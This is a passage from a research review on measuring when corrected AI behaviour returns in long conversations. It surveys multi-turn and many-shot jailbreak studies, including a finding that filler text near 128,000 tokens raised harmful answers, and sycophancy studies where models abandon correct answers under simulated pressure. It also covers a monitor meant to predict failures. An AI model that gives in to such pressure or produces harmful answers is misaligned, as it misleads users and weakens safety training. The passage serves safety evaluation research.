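The pooled hazard is 50% at turn 1, 10% at turn 9 and 1% at turn 99, even though each conversation's own hazard stays constant. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, had no power-law tail. Every harmful request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, and the share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law.

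This power law is separate from the one Anil et al. found, because their shots accumulate in one context while these attempts are independent. But both power laws are averages over unequal cases.

### The half-life of an AI agent

Researchers have debated the same ambiguity for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. The research organization METR rates its test tasks by how long they take a human. *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of this human time. Its success rate would then have a half-life, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

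Under the constant-hazard model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He suggested that a long task is a chain of steps, and that failing any one of them can fail the whole task. He also warned that some tasks may be easier per minute than others, which would make the average hazard appear to fall even if each task had a constant hazard.

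In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis had fitted the same kind of data with a Weibull curve:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if $k$ is 1, falls if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. Every model had a $k$ below 1, typically about 0.6, and humans had about 0.37.

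Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that these curves can't show a falling hazard within a task. METR's data contain each task at only one length, so comparing lengths also means comparing different tasks. Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards that differed from task to task, and the fitted $k$ was 0.53. Ord's value of 0.6 is thus compatible with his original hypothesis, and even with hazards that rise within every task, if the tasks differ enough.

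Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once and measure how often two runs both succeed. The mixture example shows why this works. Suppose each conversation is run twice with the same opening and user messages. If each conversation keeps its own constant hazard, both runs get through ten turns in 34% of cases, the average of $0.8^{20}$ for fragile conversations and $0.98^{20}$ for robust ones. If all conversations shared the same falling hazard, the two runs would be independent, and both would get through ten turns in only 21% of cases ($0.462^2$).

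The 34% is also the survival after turn 20 in the table, because two runs of ten turns carry the same total risk as one run of twenty when the hazard is constant. Zhao generalizes this into a test that compares the share of double successes at length $t$ with $S(2t)$. The share is at most $S(2t)$ if the average hazard never rises within a task, and at least $S(2t)$ if it never falls. The test assumes that runs are independent once the task is fixed, and that the hazard has the same shape in every task and differs only in level.

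When Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data, no model showed a clearly falling hazard. Results for the five strongest models in the older of two data releases pointed to a rising one. In the newer release the answer depended on where the human times came from, and with only tasks that people had actually been timed on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise. Zhao acknowledges that failing to detect a decline isn't evidence against one. (AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding for this preprint, but the central formula takes one line to check.)

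For now, it seems best to treat whether the hazard rises or falls within agent tasks as unknown. Researchers studying conversations are in a better position because they can observe the same conversation at turn 5 and at turn 20. They must still account for differences between conversations, and repeated runs are a fairly easy way to do that.

### Regression on hazards

Regression estimates how a feature of the conversation, such as a reminder or a new version of the model, changes the hazard. The simplest method uses one row of data for every turn at which a conversation is at risk. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, explain the format in a tutorial for medical researchers. A row gets a 1 if the event happens at that turn and a 0 if it doesn't. The 100 conversations in the first example become 100 + 80 + 60 = 240 rows, of which 22 contain a 1. An ordinary logistic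 regression then fits

$$\log \frac{h(t)}{1-h(t)} = \alpha_t + \beta x$$

The term $\alpha_t$ gives each turn its own baseline, so the researcher doesn't have to guess the hazard's shape. The feature $x$ might be 1 for conversations with a reminder and 0 for the others, in which case a reminder multiplies the odds of a return by $e^\beta$. If $e^\beta$ is 2, a hazard of 5% becomes 9.5%. Conversations that end early contribute no rows after they end.

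The Cox model multiplies the hazard itself:

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

The Cox model leaves the baseline $h_0(t)$ open and assumes that the feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every time. With a factor of 2, the survival of 72.7% in the first example would fall to about its square, 52.8%. The model estimates $\beta$ from the order of events, so it needs an approximation when several happen at once, as they normally do when time is a turn number. This is a reason to prefer the logistic version.

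An accelerated failure time model multiplies the time instead of the risk:

$$\log T = \mu + \theta x + \sigma\varepsilon$$

If $e^\theta$ is 2, survival takes twice as many turns to fall to any given level, so a median of 10 turns becomes 20. Developers are likely to want to know how much longer a correction lasts, and $e^\theta$ gives this directly. However, the researcher has to assume a distribution for the random term $\varepsilon$, and the wrong choice can bias the results.

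The Cox model's assumption of a constant factor often fails, and one reason is that conversations differ in their hazards. If a new correction halved the hazard in every conversation in the earlier mixture, to 0.10 in the fragile ones and 0.01 in the robust ones, the pooled hazard would be 0.50 times the old one at turn 1, 0.82 times at turn 10 and 0.98 times at turn 17. A developer would probably conclude that the new correction wears off, although it would still halve the hazard in every conversation at turn 17. The effect would seem to fade because the new correction keeps more of the fragile conversations in the risk group. Li, Krishnan and Padman found that the assumption failed in their data, though a mixture is just one possible cause.

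### Where conversations strain the assumptions

All these methods assume that conversations that end early would have gone on like otherwise similar ones that continue. This is not a problem in an experiment where every conversation runs for a fixed number of turns, but real users sometimes leave for reasons connected to the behavior. If they quit when replies start to get worse, conversations that were about to show a return drop out of the data first, and the estimated hazard is too low.

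The pooled hazard can also rise when no individual conversation's hazard does, because some kinds of conversation end sooner than others. Suppose that half of all conversations are quick factual questions with a hazard of 0.02, and half are personal conversations with a hazard of 0.10. After each turn, 30% of the remaining factual conversations end without a return, but only 5% of the personal ones do. The pooled hazard then rises from 0.06 at turn 1 to 0.09 at turn 10. Separate curves for the two kinds of conversation would show that the hazard is constant within each.

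A researcher who doesn't know why conversations ended early can still calculate how much the reasons might matter. In the first example, the chance of a return within three turns would be 22% if none of the 27 conversations that ended early would have shown a return, and 49% if all of them would have. If the records contain the reasons, the researcher can correct for them by weighting the conversations that continued. For example, if only half of the conversations of some kind last until turn 10, each one that does counts twice.

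A survival curve for the first return also doesn't show what happens afterward. In Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations, models went back to safe replies hundreds of times after giving an unsafe one. Suppose the behavior has a 0.05 probability of returning at each turn while it is absent, and a 0.5 probability of stopping after each bad reply. Over 50 turns, 92% of conversations would contain at least one return, but in the long run only about 9% of replies would be bad. For such cases, Piller and colleagues describe multi-state models, which estimate separate hazards for entering and leaving a state. For corrected behavior, the hazard of a second return is worth estimating separately, because by then the context contains a bad reply that can act as a demonstration.

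Probing the model only every few turns makes the time of return less precise. If the behavior is absent at turn 5 and present at turn 10, it returned somewhere in between. Dementia studies have the same problem because patients come in for tests at fixed intervals. *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification* gives a version of the proportional-hazards model for such data, with a separate baseline hazard for each interval. A hazard of 20% per five-turn interval corresponds to about 4.4% per turn if the risk is even across the interval. Widely spaced probes also miss returns that end before the next probe. If the model has a 0.5 probability of recovering on each turn, a return at turn 6 has only about a 6% chance of lasting until turn 10.

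Judge errors distort a first-return analysis more than a per-turn rate. If a judge model wrongly flags 1% of good replies, the per-turn rate is off by at most one percentage point. But a first-return analysis stops at the first flag, so by turn 50, 39.5% of conversations would be counted as returns even if the model never misbehaved. Having people check every flagged first return would remove most of these false alarms, and they would have at most one to check per conversation.

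## What survival studies of multi-turn conversations have found

To measure return, an ideal survival study would take a behavior that a developer has documented as corrected, run the same conversations through the model before and after the correction, and record when the behavior first appears in each conversation. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such study.

The closest study to measuring the return of corrected behavior is *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared two models before and after general safety training. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who pressured a model over many turns. Li, Krishnan and Padman measured how long models kept answering correctly, and Bogdanov and colleagues measured how long an agent's patience lasted.

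| Study | Event | Limit | Sample | Model tested before correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | First reply with a safety score below 2, on a scale from −3 to 3 | 10 turns | 3,227 dialogues, two model sizes | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | First reply that asserts the user's false belief | 25 turns | 200 questions, seven models | For one small model, but not comparably |
| Cheng and colleagues | First reply that crosses a boundary, such as promising a patient that nothing will go wrong | 20 turns | 50 simulated patients, three models | No |
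| Li, Krishnan and Padman | First abandonment of a correct answer | 8 challenges | 36,951 turns, nine models | No |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | First choice of a small immediate reward over a larger later one | 20 steps | 84,540 runs, eight models | No |

### Before and after safety training

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a public model that reads images as well as text, on 12,934 dialogues with safe and helpful replies. They then used reinforcement learning, with another model writing each new user message in response to the trained model's last reply. The reward combined the average score of a dialogue's turns with the score of its worst turn, so one bad reply lowered the reward substantially even in a long dialogue.

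An automatic judge then scored the replies in a separate set of dialogues. The first row of the table is a Kaplan–Meier estimate.

| | 3B, before | 3B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure through turn 8 | 6.0% | 67.7% | 12.9% | 71.2% |
| Dialogues with any unsafe reply | 82.1% | 32.2% | 67.9% | 28.2% |
| Dialogues with an unsafe final reply | 55.7% | 2.6% | 44.3% | 3.4% |

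For the 3B model, this improvement is equivalent to a constant hazard falling from about 30% per turn to about 5%. The trained models also seem to recover from unsafe replies far more often. About two-thirds of the dialogues with an unsafe reply ended on one before training, compared with about one in ten afterwards.

The cutoff of 2 is odd because it would fail a model that only said "No". The judge's instructions give a bare refusal a score of 0 or 1. Hu and colleagues also report survival through turn 10 for other cutoffs. Training raised it from 4% to 71% with the cutoff at 2, and from 9% to 80% when only harmful replies (scores below 0) counted as failures, so most of the improvement didn't come from more polite refusals.

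The timing of the failures is harder to interpret. The dialogues open safely and introduce a risk at an arbitrary later turn, so a model that fails at turn 6 may be failing on the first harmful request it received. According to the paper, the attacks also get stronger as the dialogues get longer. More than half of the dialogues have six turns or fewer, so the late part of the curve depends on the longer ones.

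The same paper provides better evidence on whether the correction weakens, from a test of the 3B model on SafeMT, a benchmark that other researchers built. The first two rows give the share of attacks that succeeded at each dialogue length, and the third is calculated from them.

| | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.55% | 41.85% | 38.40% | 33.50% |
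| After training | 6.15% | 16.65% | 17.65% | 20.75% |
| Reduction | 76% | 60% | 54% | 38% |

Training lowered the attack success rate at every dialogue length, as Hu and colleagues point out, but it prevented about three-quarters of the successful attacks in two-turn dialogues and well under half in eight-turn ones. Taking two turns as the starting point, the recovery fraction at eight turns is 75% if the baseline is the untrained model's rate at two turns, and 53% if it is that model's rate at eight. These are different dialogues, not the same ones observed at successive turns, so the longer ones may contain requests that the training covered less well. Even so, the decline looks more like a correction that wears off than anything in the survival curves does.

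Training on multi-turn dialogues improved the 3B model more than training on single-turn examples. In the main test, a dialogue passed if its average scores for safety and helpfulness were both high, and 12.6% passed before training. Fine-tuning on single-turn examples raised the pass rate to 21.8%, while fine-tuning on multi-turn dialogues raised it to 41.6%. Adding reinforcement learning raised the multi-turn model's rate to 55.5% but lowered the single-turn model's rate to 17.1%. This fits the many-shot experiments, where fine-tuning on longer contexts flattened the curve but fine-tuning on short ones did not.

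Single-turn tests can also miss differences between corrections. Two earlier training methods gave the 7B model similar single-turn safety scores of 77.1% and 74.5%. In the multi-turn test, the model scored 37.3% with the first method and 55.2% with the second.

### Giving in to a persistent user

Post-training often aims to reduce sycophancy, so a model that starts with the correct position and gives it up under pressure may be returning to behavior that training had corrected. In *SPINE*, Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who firmly believed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. It read each of the tested model's replies, picked one of 24 rhetorical tactics, and wrote a one-sentence challenge. A conversation ended at turn 25, or earlier if the tested model asserted the false belief as a general truth. Half of the 200 opening questions contained a false factual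 assumption, and the other half asked for advice based on a stereotype.

By turn 25, GPT-5.6 Terra had given in on 65% of the factual questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 97%, with the other two commercial models in between. On the stereotypes, the four models gave in on between 20% and 62%. The factual figures include the 2–8% of questions where the first reply did not state the correct position, and these cases reflect ignorance rather than a return of corrected behavior.

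These rates depend heavily on the simulated user. With fixed, prewritten challenges, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 20% of the factual questions by turn 5, compared with 50% when the user adapted to its replies. With a weaker model playing the adaptive user, the rate of giving in by turn 25 was 75% instead of 92%. The tested models' positions also weakened more often in turns with an emotional appeal (44%) than in turns with a fallacious logical argument (20%).

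Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated mental-health conversations with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. The first breach came at turn 9.21 on average when the patient followed a prepared path, and at turn 4.64 when the patient adapted to the model's replies. The overall breach rates were similar, so recording only whether a breach happened would have missed most of the difference.

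The 9.21 doesn't measure how long a model's boundaries hold, because the prepared path itself can delay the breach. In one example profile, the first six rounds are about café work and roommate trouble. The averages also appear to cover only conversations that had a breach, so a very safe model whose only breach in 50 conversations came at turn 2 would have an average of just 2. Tang and colleagues avoid this by counting a conversation without a collapse as 25 turns, which makes their average a restricted mean. On the factual questions, it was 14.7 turns for GPT-5.6 Terra and 6.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

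Neither study shows how the models behaved before correction. *SPINE* could have provided this comparison, since it included the base and post-trained versions of Olmo 3 7B. But the base model often repeated one reply, and the judge scored a repeated correct reply as holding firm. Because of this scoring, the fact that the base model "gave in" on 8% of the stereotype questions and the instruction-tuned model on 44% is no reason to think that post-training made the model worse.

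A model may also change its answer without any pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measured this by planting a verdict in the assistant's earlier reply and following it with a neutral remark from the user. At the end of its first stage of pre-training, Olmo 3 7B abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark. The rate should be much lower for a finished assistant. Still, a survival study of sycophancy needs a neutral condition too, because otherwise it counts ordinary inconsistency as giving in. (This work follows models from pre-training through post-training, but with a single follow-up turn, so it can't show how the hazard develops.)

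### Does accumulated drift protect a model?

Li, Krishnan and Padman tried to explain why some conversations fail sooner than others. They took questions that a model had first answered correctly and challenged the answer up to eight times, with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which are now much less capable than the best current models.

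Their main explanatory variable was drift in the user's messages. Prompt-to-prompt drift is the cosine distance between two successive messages, and cumulative drift is the sum of these distances so far:

$$D_{\text{cum}}(t) = \sum_{s=2}^{t} D_{\text{p2p}}(s)$$

Abrupt changes between user messages were associated with earlier failure. For GPT-4o, the Cox model gave a hazard ratio of about 4.7, and the accelerated failure time model estimated that such changes cut the time to failure by about 85%. The paper calls these changes semantic shifts, but the subject of the conversation hardly changed. The user's messages came from eight fixed templates, so the drift score depends largely on which template followed which. Two of the templates name a specific wrong answer, and moving to one of them could produce both a high drift score and a failure. The regression had no variable for the template,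 so it can't separate the effect of a message's abruptness from the effect of its content.

More surprisingly, cumulative drift appeared to protect the models. In the accelerated failure time model, it lengthened the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that models adapt to a changing conversation. There is a simpler explanation based on an analysis of their method, but they did not test it.

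Cumulative drift is a sum over turns, so conversations that survive longer add more terms. Suppose every message differs from the last by 0.5 and drift has no effect on survival. A conversation that fails at turn 2 has a total of 0.5, and one that reaches turn 8 has a total of 3.5, so high totals would go with long survival in every data set. This would affect the accelerated failure time model, which uses one summary of drift per conversation, if that summary covers only the turns up to the failure.

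The Cox model removes this problem by comparing conversations at the same turn, but a subtler one remains. In the earlier mixture, half the conversations are fragile and half are robust, with hazards of 0.20 and 0.02 after a calm message. We can assume that an abrupt message doubles both hazards and that earlier messages have no lasting effect. We can then compare conversations that reach turn 6 after five calm turns with those that reach it after five abrupt turns, when both groups receive a calm message at turn 6.

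| First five turns | Fragile share of survivors | Hazard at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 27% | 6.8% |
| Abrupt | 9% | 3.6% |

A history of abrupt messages seems to halve the risk, but only because it has already removed most of the fragile conversations.

The paper argues that the protective effect "is not a statistical artifact" because the two kinds of survival model give consistent results. This is good evidence that the Cox model's assumption of a constant factor didn't cause the effect. But both models used the same conversations, so survivorship could bias both results in the same direction.

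The paper also reports that conversations in the top quarter of cumulative drift had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, while low-risk conversations lasted at least 7.8. Taken literally, this contradicts the claim that cumulative drift is protective. The top quarter may be mislabeled, because a table with the same figures groups conversations by each model's predicted risk rather than by drift.

An experiment could settle the question by using prewritten histories, so that no conversation has to survive earlier turns to be included. The assistant would hold its correct answer in every history, while the user's messages would be calm in some and abrupt in others. The researcher would then send the same challenge after each history. If models really adapt to abrupt messages, they should hold their answer more often after the abrupt histories.

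### Predicting a failure before it happens

Li, Krishnan and Padman also turned their survival model into a monitor. At each turn $t$, it estimates the probability of a failure within the next two turns, given that none has happened yet:

$$\text{Risk}(t) = 1 - \frac{\hat{S}(t+2)}{\hat{S}(t)}$$

If the estimated survival is 0.80 at turn 3 and 0.60 at turn 5, the risk at turn 3 is 25%. The monitor raises an alert when the risk passes a threshold chosen on the training data.

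In the test, the monitor gave an alert before 76% of the failures, with a median warning of two turns, and gave a false alert in 19% of the conversations that had no failure. A simpler monitor that tracked only drift gave an alert before 62% of the failures and a false alert in 32% of the conversations without one. The predictions can be useful even if cumulative drift doesn't protect against failure, because a variable can predict a failure without causing it.

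The test covered only 140 conversations, of which 88 failed. (The full data must include more than 4,000 conversations, so this is far short of the 20% that the paper describes as held out.) The high failure rate also makes the alerts look more reliable than they would be for a well-corrected behavior. If the behavior returned in 100 of 10,000 conversations and the monitor's two rates stayed the same, the monitor would correctly flag 76 conversations and wrongly flag 1,881, so only about 4% of its alerts would be right. That might be acceptable if an alert only triggers a quick second check, but not if it ends the conversation.

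### Why nobody can assume the shape of the hazard

Bogdanov and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models differ in when they fail. Their task is an adaptation of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or get two by waiting. At each of 20 steps, a model chose between waiting and eating. It ate early in 17.6% of runs, according to the paper's summary. (The 14,025 early endings it counts are 16.6% of the total.)

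Eating the marshmallow is very different from the return of a corrected behavior, because nobody had trained the models not to eat it and assigned personas had a strong effect. The odds of eating it at a given step were 8.65 times as high for models told to play a child as for models told to play an adult, which may only mean that the models played their roles well.

Across all models, the hazard was 6.2% at the first step and averaged about 0.7% after that. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early peak, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had two peaks. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat hazards, but the analysis contains only 15 early endings for GPT-4o mini, far too few to distinguish a flat hazard from other shapes.

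The early peak could come from mixing conditions, since runs with a child persona would leave the risk group first. Mixing constant hazards can't produce a second peak, so the risk probably rose during some runs in the models that had one. The models could see the step number, which might be enough to cause a late change.

*SPINE* shows hazards with different shapes in a setting closer to the return of corrected behavior. Tang and colleagues conclude that collapse rates increase with conversation length, but their rates are cumulative, so they would increase even if the hazard fell. The table gives average hazards per turn on the factual questions, calculated from the published collapse rates after excluding conversations that began with a wrong answer.

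| Model | Turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 32% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 14% | 9% | 8% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 8% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 6% | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 9% | 7% | 8% | 8% | 5% |

Gemini's hazard doubled after turn 5, and too few of its conversations lasted past turn 10 to estimate the hazard beyond that point. Claude's hazard fell by about nine-tenths. Olmo's stayed roughly flat, but Olmo read only the ten most recent turns, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others.

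Claude's falling hazard may reflect a mixture of easy and hard questions rather than growing resistance. Repeated runs could separate the two explanations, and Tang and colleagues already have some for DeepSeek. They ran it at four settings of sampling randomness, and its collapse rate by turn 25 was between 91% and 93% each time. If DeepSeek collapses on the same questions at about the same turns in every run, differences between questions probably explain much of its falling hazard. Such differences can't explain Gemini's rising hazard, but the pressure may have grown rather than the model weakened, because the simulated user had to bring a new argument every turn.

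Assuming the wrong shape for the hazard over time can lead to large forecasting errors. Suppose a developer tests for five turns and extrapolates at a constant hazard. For Claude Sonnet 5, this predicts that 96% of the factual conversations will have collapsed by turn 25, but 74% did. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it predicts 78% by turn 10, but the actual figure was 93%. GPT-5.6 Terra gave in on none of the 100 stereotype questions in the first five turns, so the forecast for turn 25 would be zero, but it had given in on 20 by then.

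## Separating the effect of turns from the effect of a longer context

If a corrected behavior returns more often at turn 40 than at turn 5, the number of turns is only one possible cause, because several other factors, including context length, increase with it. To find out which ones matter, a researcher has to vary one and hold the others fixed.

| What grows with the turn number | Control |
|---|---|
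| Tokens in the context | Filler of the same length with no relevant content |
| Number of messages | The same text in one message |
| Distance from the system prompt | The same text, with the instruction moved next to the last message |
| The model's own bad replies | The same conversation, with good replies of equal length in their place |
| The user's pressure | The same number of turns, with neutral user messages |
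| Changes of topic | The same test question after a conversation on another subject |

*Reset Is Not Recovery* used the control for pressure and found that turns without pressure had almost no lasting effect. Four other studies together cover most of the rest of the list.

### Length against the number of shots

In the many-shot experiments, every extra shot also made the prompt longer, so the power law could partly reflect the added length. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of length from the effect of the number of shots. They built three sets of harmful questions and answers, each filling about 128,000 tokens: 128 long examples, 512 medium ones, or 2,048 short ones. After some number of examples, the model received one of 50 harmful requests that models had refused when asked directly. The researchers tested public models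 from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

The table shows the share of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 70B. The lengths are approximate, calculated from the number of examples and their intended size.

| Context length | Long examples (1,000 tokens each) | Medium examples (250 tokens) | Short examples (64 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 61% | 34% | 73% |
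| 2,000 tokens | 61% | 4% | 62% |
| 8,000 tokens | 6% | 2% | 68% |
| 32,000 tokens | 2% | 4% | 23% |
| 64,000 tokens | 3% | 4% | 31% |
| 128,000 tokens | 88% | 85% | 80% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that length matters more than the number of examples. The table supports this at the far end of the context window, where the rate jumps to at least 80% whether the context holds 128 examples or 2,048. The number of examples is a poor predictor, since with 128 of them the rate was 88%, 4% or 68%, depending on how long each one was. But length is no better a predictor in the middle of the range, where the rate at 8,000 tokens was anywhere from 2% to 68%. The conclusion therefore seems safe only for the far end of the window.

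Many curves rose, fell and rose again. The early peak usually came at 500 to 1,000 tokens, and the second rise occurred near the maximum length. The second rise was far from universal. With medium examples, the rate at 128,000 tokens was 85% for Llama 3.1 70B and 87% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but 14% and 4% for the two larger Qwen models and zero for the two smaller Llama models.

Most of these runs also began with an instruction that invited misbehavior. When the researchers used an ordinary helpful-assistant instruction instead, the early peak disappeared. With up to 64 medium examples, each of the six models gave harmful answers at most 2% of the time. The late jump remained, at 92% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 78% for Llama 3.1 70B.

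This suggests another explanation for the fall in the middle, which Kim and colleagues link to the general decline in models' abilities over long contexts. The instruction to misbehave may have lost its influence as more text came between it and the final request. An ordinary instruction has no such influence to lose, and the rise and fall did not appear with one.

The late jump is more relevant to the return of corrected behavior because it doesn't depend on a bad instruction. But it happens near the limit of how much text these models can read, where they may work badly. The judge's instructions focused on whether the model refused or agreed, so the judge may have counted some confused replies as harmful. The five repeated runs also used the same 50 requests, so their small error bars reflect the order of the examples and not the choice of requests. With 50 requests, the 95% confidence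 interval around a rate of 85% is about 20 points wide. These are also older public models, and there is no particular reason to expect a jump at 128,000 tokens in newer models that accept a million.

### Harmless text and the trouble with filler

Kim and colleagues also kept the context length fixed and varied the text that filled it, using ordinary questions and answers, essays by Paul Graham, and meaningless Latin-like placeholder text. These runs all used the instruction that invited misbehavior. With that instruction alone, Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful answers about 3% of the time. The table shows the results with added text.

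| Added text | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 4% | 2% | 4% | 85% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 90% | 45% | 1% | 33% |
| Essays | 21% | 91% | 47% | 15% |
| Meaningless prose | 47% | 56% | 28% | 95% |

In the Llama models, harmless or meaningless text often worked as well as harmful examples, or better. A study with only harmful examples would have made the effect appear to come from those examples, when essays could also produce it.

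Content can still matter. At 8,000 tokens, the rates for essays and harmful examples differed by 89 points. Kim and colleagues mention that Llama's developers had trained the model against long runs of harmful examples, so such examples may now prompt refusals, which could explain the gap. Consistent with this, harmful examples raised the rate in the unaligned base version of Llama 3.1 8B, while harmless ones didn't. In the post-trained version, harmful examples had less effect and harmless ones had more, apparently because of post-training.

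The bottom two rows also show that the result of a filler control can depend on the filler. Both kinds of text are irrelevant to the request, yet at 128,000 tokens the rate was 15% with the essays and 95% with the Latin. A researcher who used only one of them would have concluded either that length has fairly little effect or that it explains nearly all of the result, depending on the choice. It seems best to use at least two kinds of filler and report the results for each.

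None of this refutes the power law. For Llama 3.1 8B, the NLL of a harmful answer fell steadily as shots accumulated, while the sampled rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. Kim and colleagues prefer sampled rates partly because NLL tends to fall as the context grows. If they're right, some of the decline that Anil et al. fitted may come from length, and a filler control scored by NLL would show how much. But length can't fully explain the effect in every model. In Claude 2.0, many examples of discrimination didn't make the model more willing to help with deception, though they lengthened the prompt.

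The published runs with filler all had a bad instruction before it, so none combined harmless filler with an ordinary instruction. Of these conditions, the untested one is closest to a user pasting in a long report and then asking a question.

### Copies of real coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied a filler control to real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands. Volunteers donated 57 sessions from two such agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI.

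The researchers measured drift by snapshot probing, in which they asked each test question in a copy of the session and then discarded the copy. Li and colleagues had used much the same method in their eight-round dialogues, but the sessions in this study had up to 2,484 user turns.

The main test questions asked about the model itself, such as its favorite programming language. A reply that disclaimed any preference scored 3, and one that named a favorite without hedging scored 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the scoring. For each real context there was a filler context with the same number of characters and the same turn structure, but with meaningless Latin-like text. The drift gap is the difference between the two scores:

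$$\Delta = S_{\text{filler}} - S_{\text{real}}$$

A positive gap means that the real session moved the model further from the standard assistant manner than equally long nonsense did.

Ding and colleagues gave one session of 1,242 turns to 23 models from ten organizations, with probes at 12 points. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the models. It ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, although the researchers probed Kimi at only one point. On simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, 21 of 22 models showed no gap. The real session therefore hadn't impaired the models generally, though questions this easy would reveal only severe impairment.

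The gap depends partly on a model's starting score. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, and the paper treats this apparent stability as an important open question. But Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 after filler, so its score could not fall much further. GPT-4o had a larger gap, falling from 2.95 to 2.57, but it still sounded much more like a standard assistant than Opus 4.1 did.

### Early drift that does not build up

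If long sessions gradually weakened a correction, the gap should grow as a session continues. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first measured point and shrank slightly later. Early in the main session, the gap appeared at different points for different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single agent step (one action by the tool-using model). Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 0.04 after five steps and 0.68 after 25.

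However, the method made a flat curve more likely. Most runs showed the model a fixed window of roughly 30,000 characters of the session, so the amount of text it read hardly changed between the middle of the session and the end. Ding and colleagues also ran a test with complete contexts and found a change of 0.01 from beginning to end (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.18). The average gap in the 57-session test was about 0.17, so the gap could have doubled and the change would still fall within that interval.

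Summarizing the conversation through compaction didn't reliably restore the original behavior either. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.02.

In the most informative control, text from an unrelated real session replaced the session's own text and shifted the model about as much (the difference was 0.013 points). Shuffling the session's own text also made little difference (0.018 points). The conversation's particular history therefore doesn't cause the drift. The drift looks more like a response to being in the middle of real work, which would also explain why it starts early and persists after the conversation is summarized. Such a change could still count as return if post-training had made stated preferences rare, but it would be wrong to say that the correction wore off.

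### How much of the drift came from filler?

The drift gap excludes the filler's own effect, which may have been large. In one comparison, the score after a real session was 0.684 points lower than the score with no earlier context, but only 0.200 points lower than the score after filler. Taken at face value, these figures mean that nonsense filler lowered the score by about 0.48 points, more than twice the further drop from real content. This is hard to reconcile with Ding and colleagues' statement that content-free contexts don't produce the shift. Measuring total drift requires a no-context condition as well.

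The scoring is another weak point. Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.42 for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 on 190 replies. The two judges gave the same score 61% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time. Their scores gave the same average gap, 0.32. But in the 57-session test of Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges. When a model's gap is small, whether any drift is measured can depend on the judge.

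The judges agreed more closely on which models drift more. Even the newest models differ widely. In tests from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

*ContextEcho* also provides evidence on whether an instruction's effect weakens with distance. In some copies, the researchers inserted a short exchange reminding the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences, followed by an example of a terse answer. On ten sessions with Sonnet 5, the average score was 2.91 with this exchange and 1.54 without it. Scores stayed near the top of the scale even when about 100 of the model's messages came between the reminder and the question. The effect of restating the session's goal, however, faded over the same distance. In the persona experiments by Leins and colleagues, reminders helped only briefly, but the software deleted each one after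 a single reply. A reminder's effect may last much longer if the reminder stays in the context, at least for this behavior.

Part of the improvement did not depend on the reminder's content. The researchers also inserted exchanges of the same form about unrelated things, such as unit conversions. These placebos raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, producing a quarter to almost half of the full improvement. A study of reminders that has no placebo will probably overestimate the effect of the wording.

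The main session was a transcript of Claude at work, so most of the 23 models read replies from another developer's model instead of their own. The models' own output could also cause drift, but Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured this effect.

### The same information in one message or several

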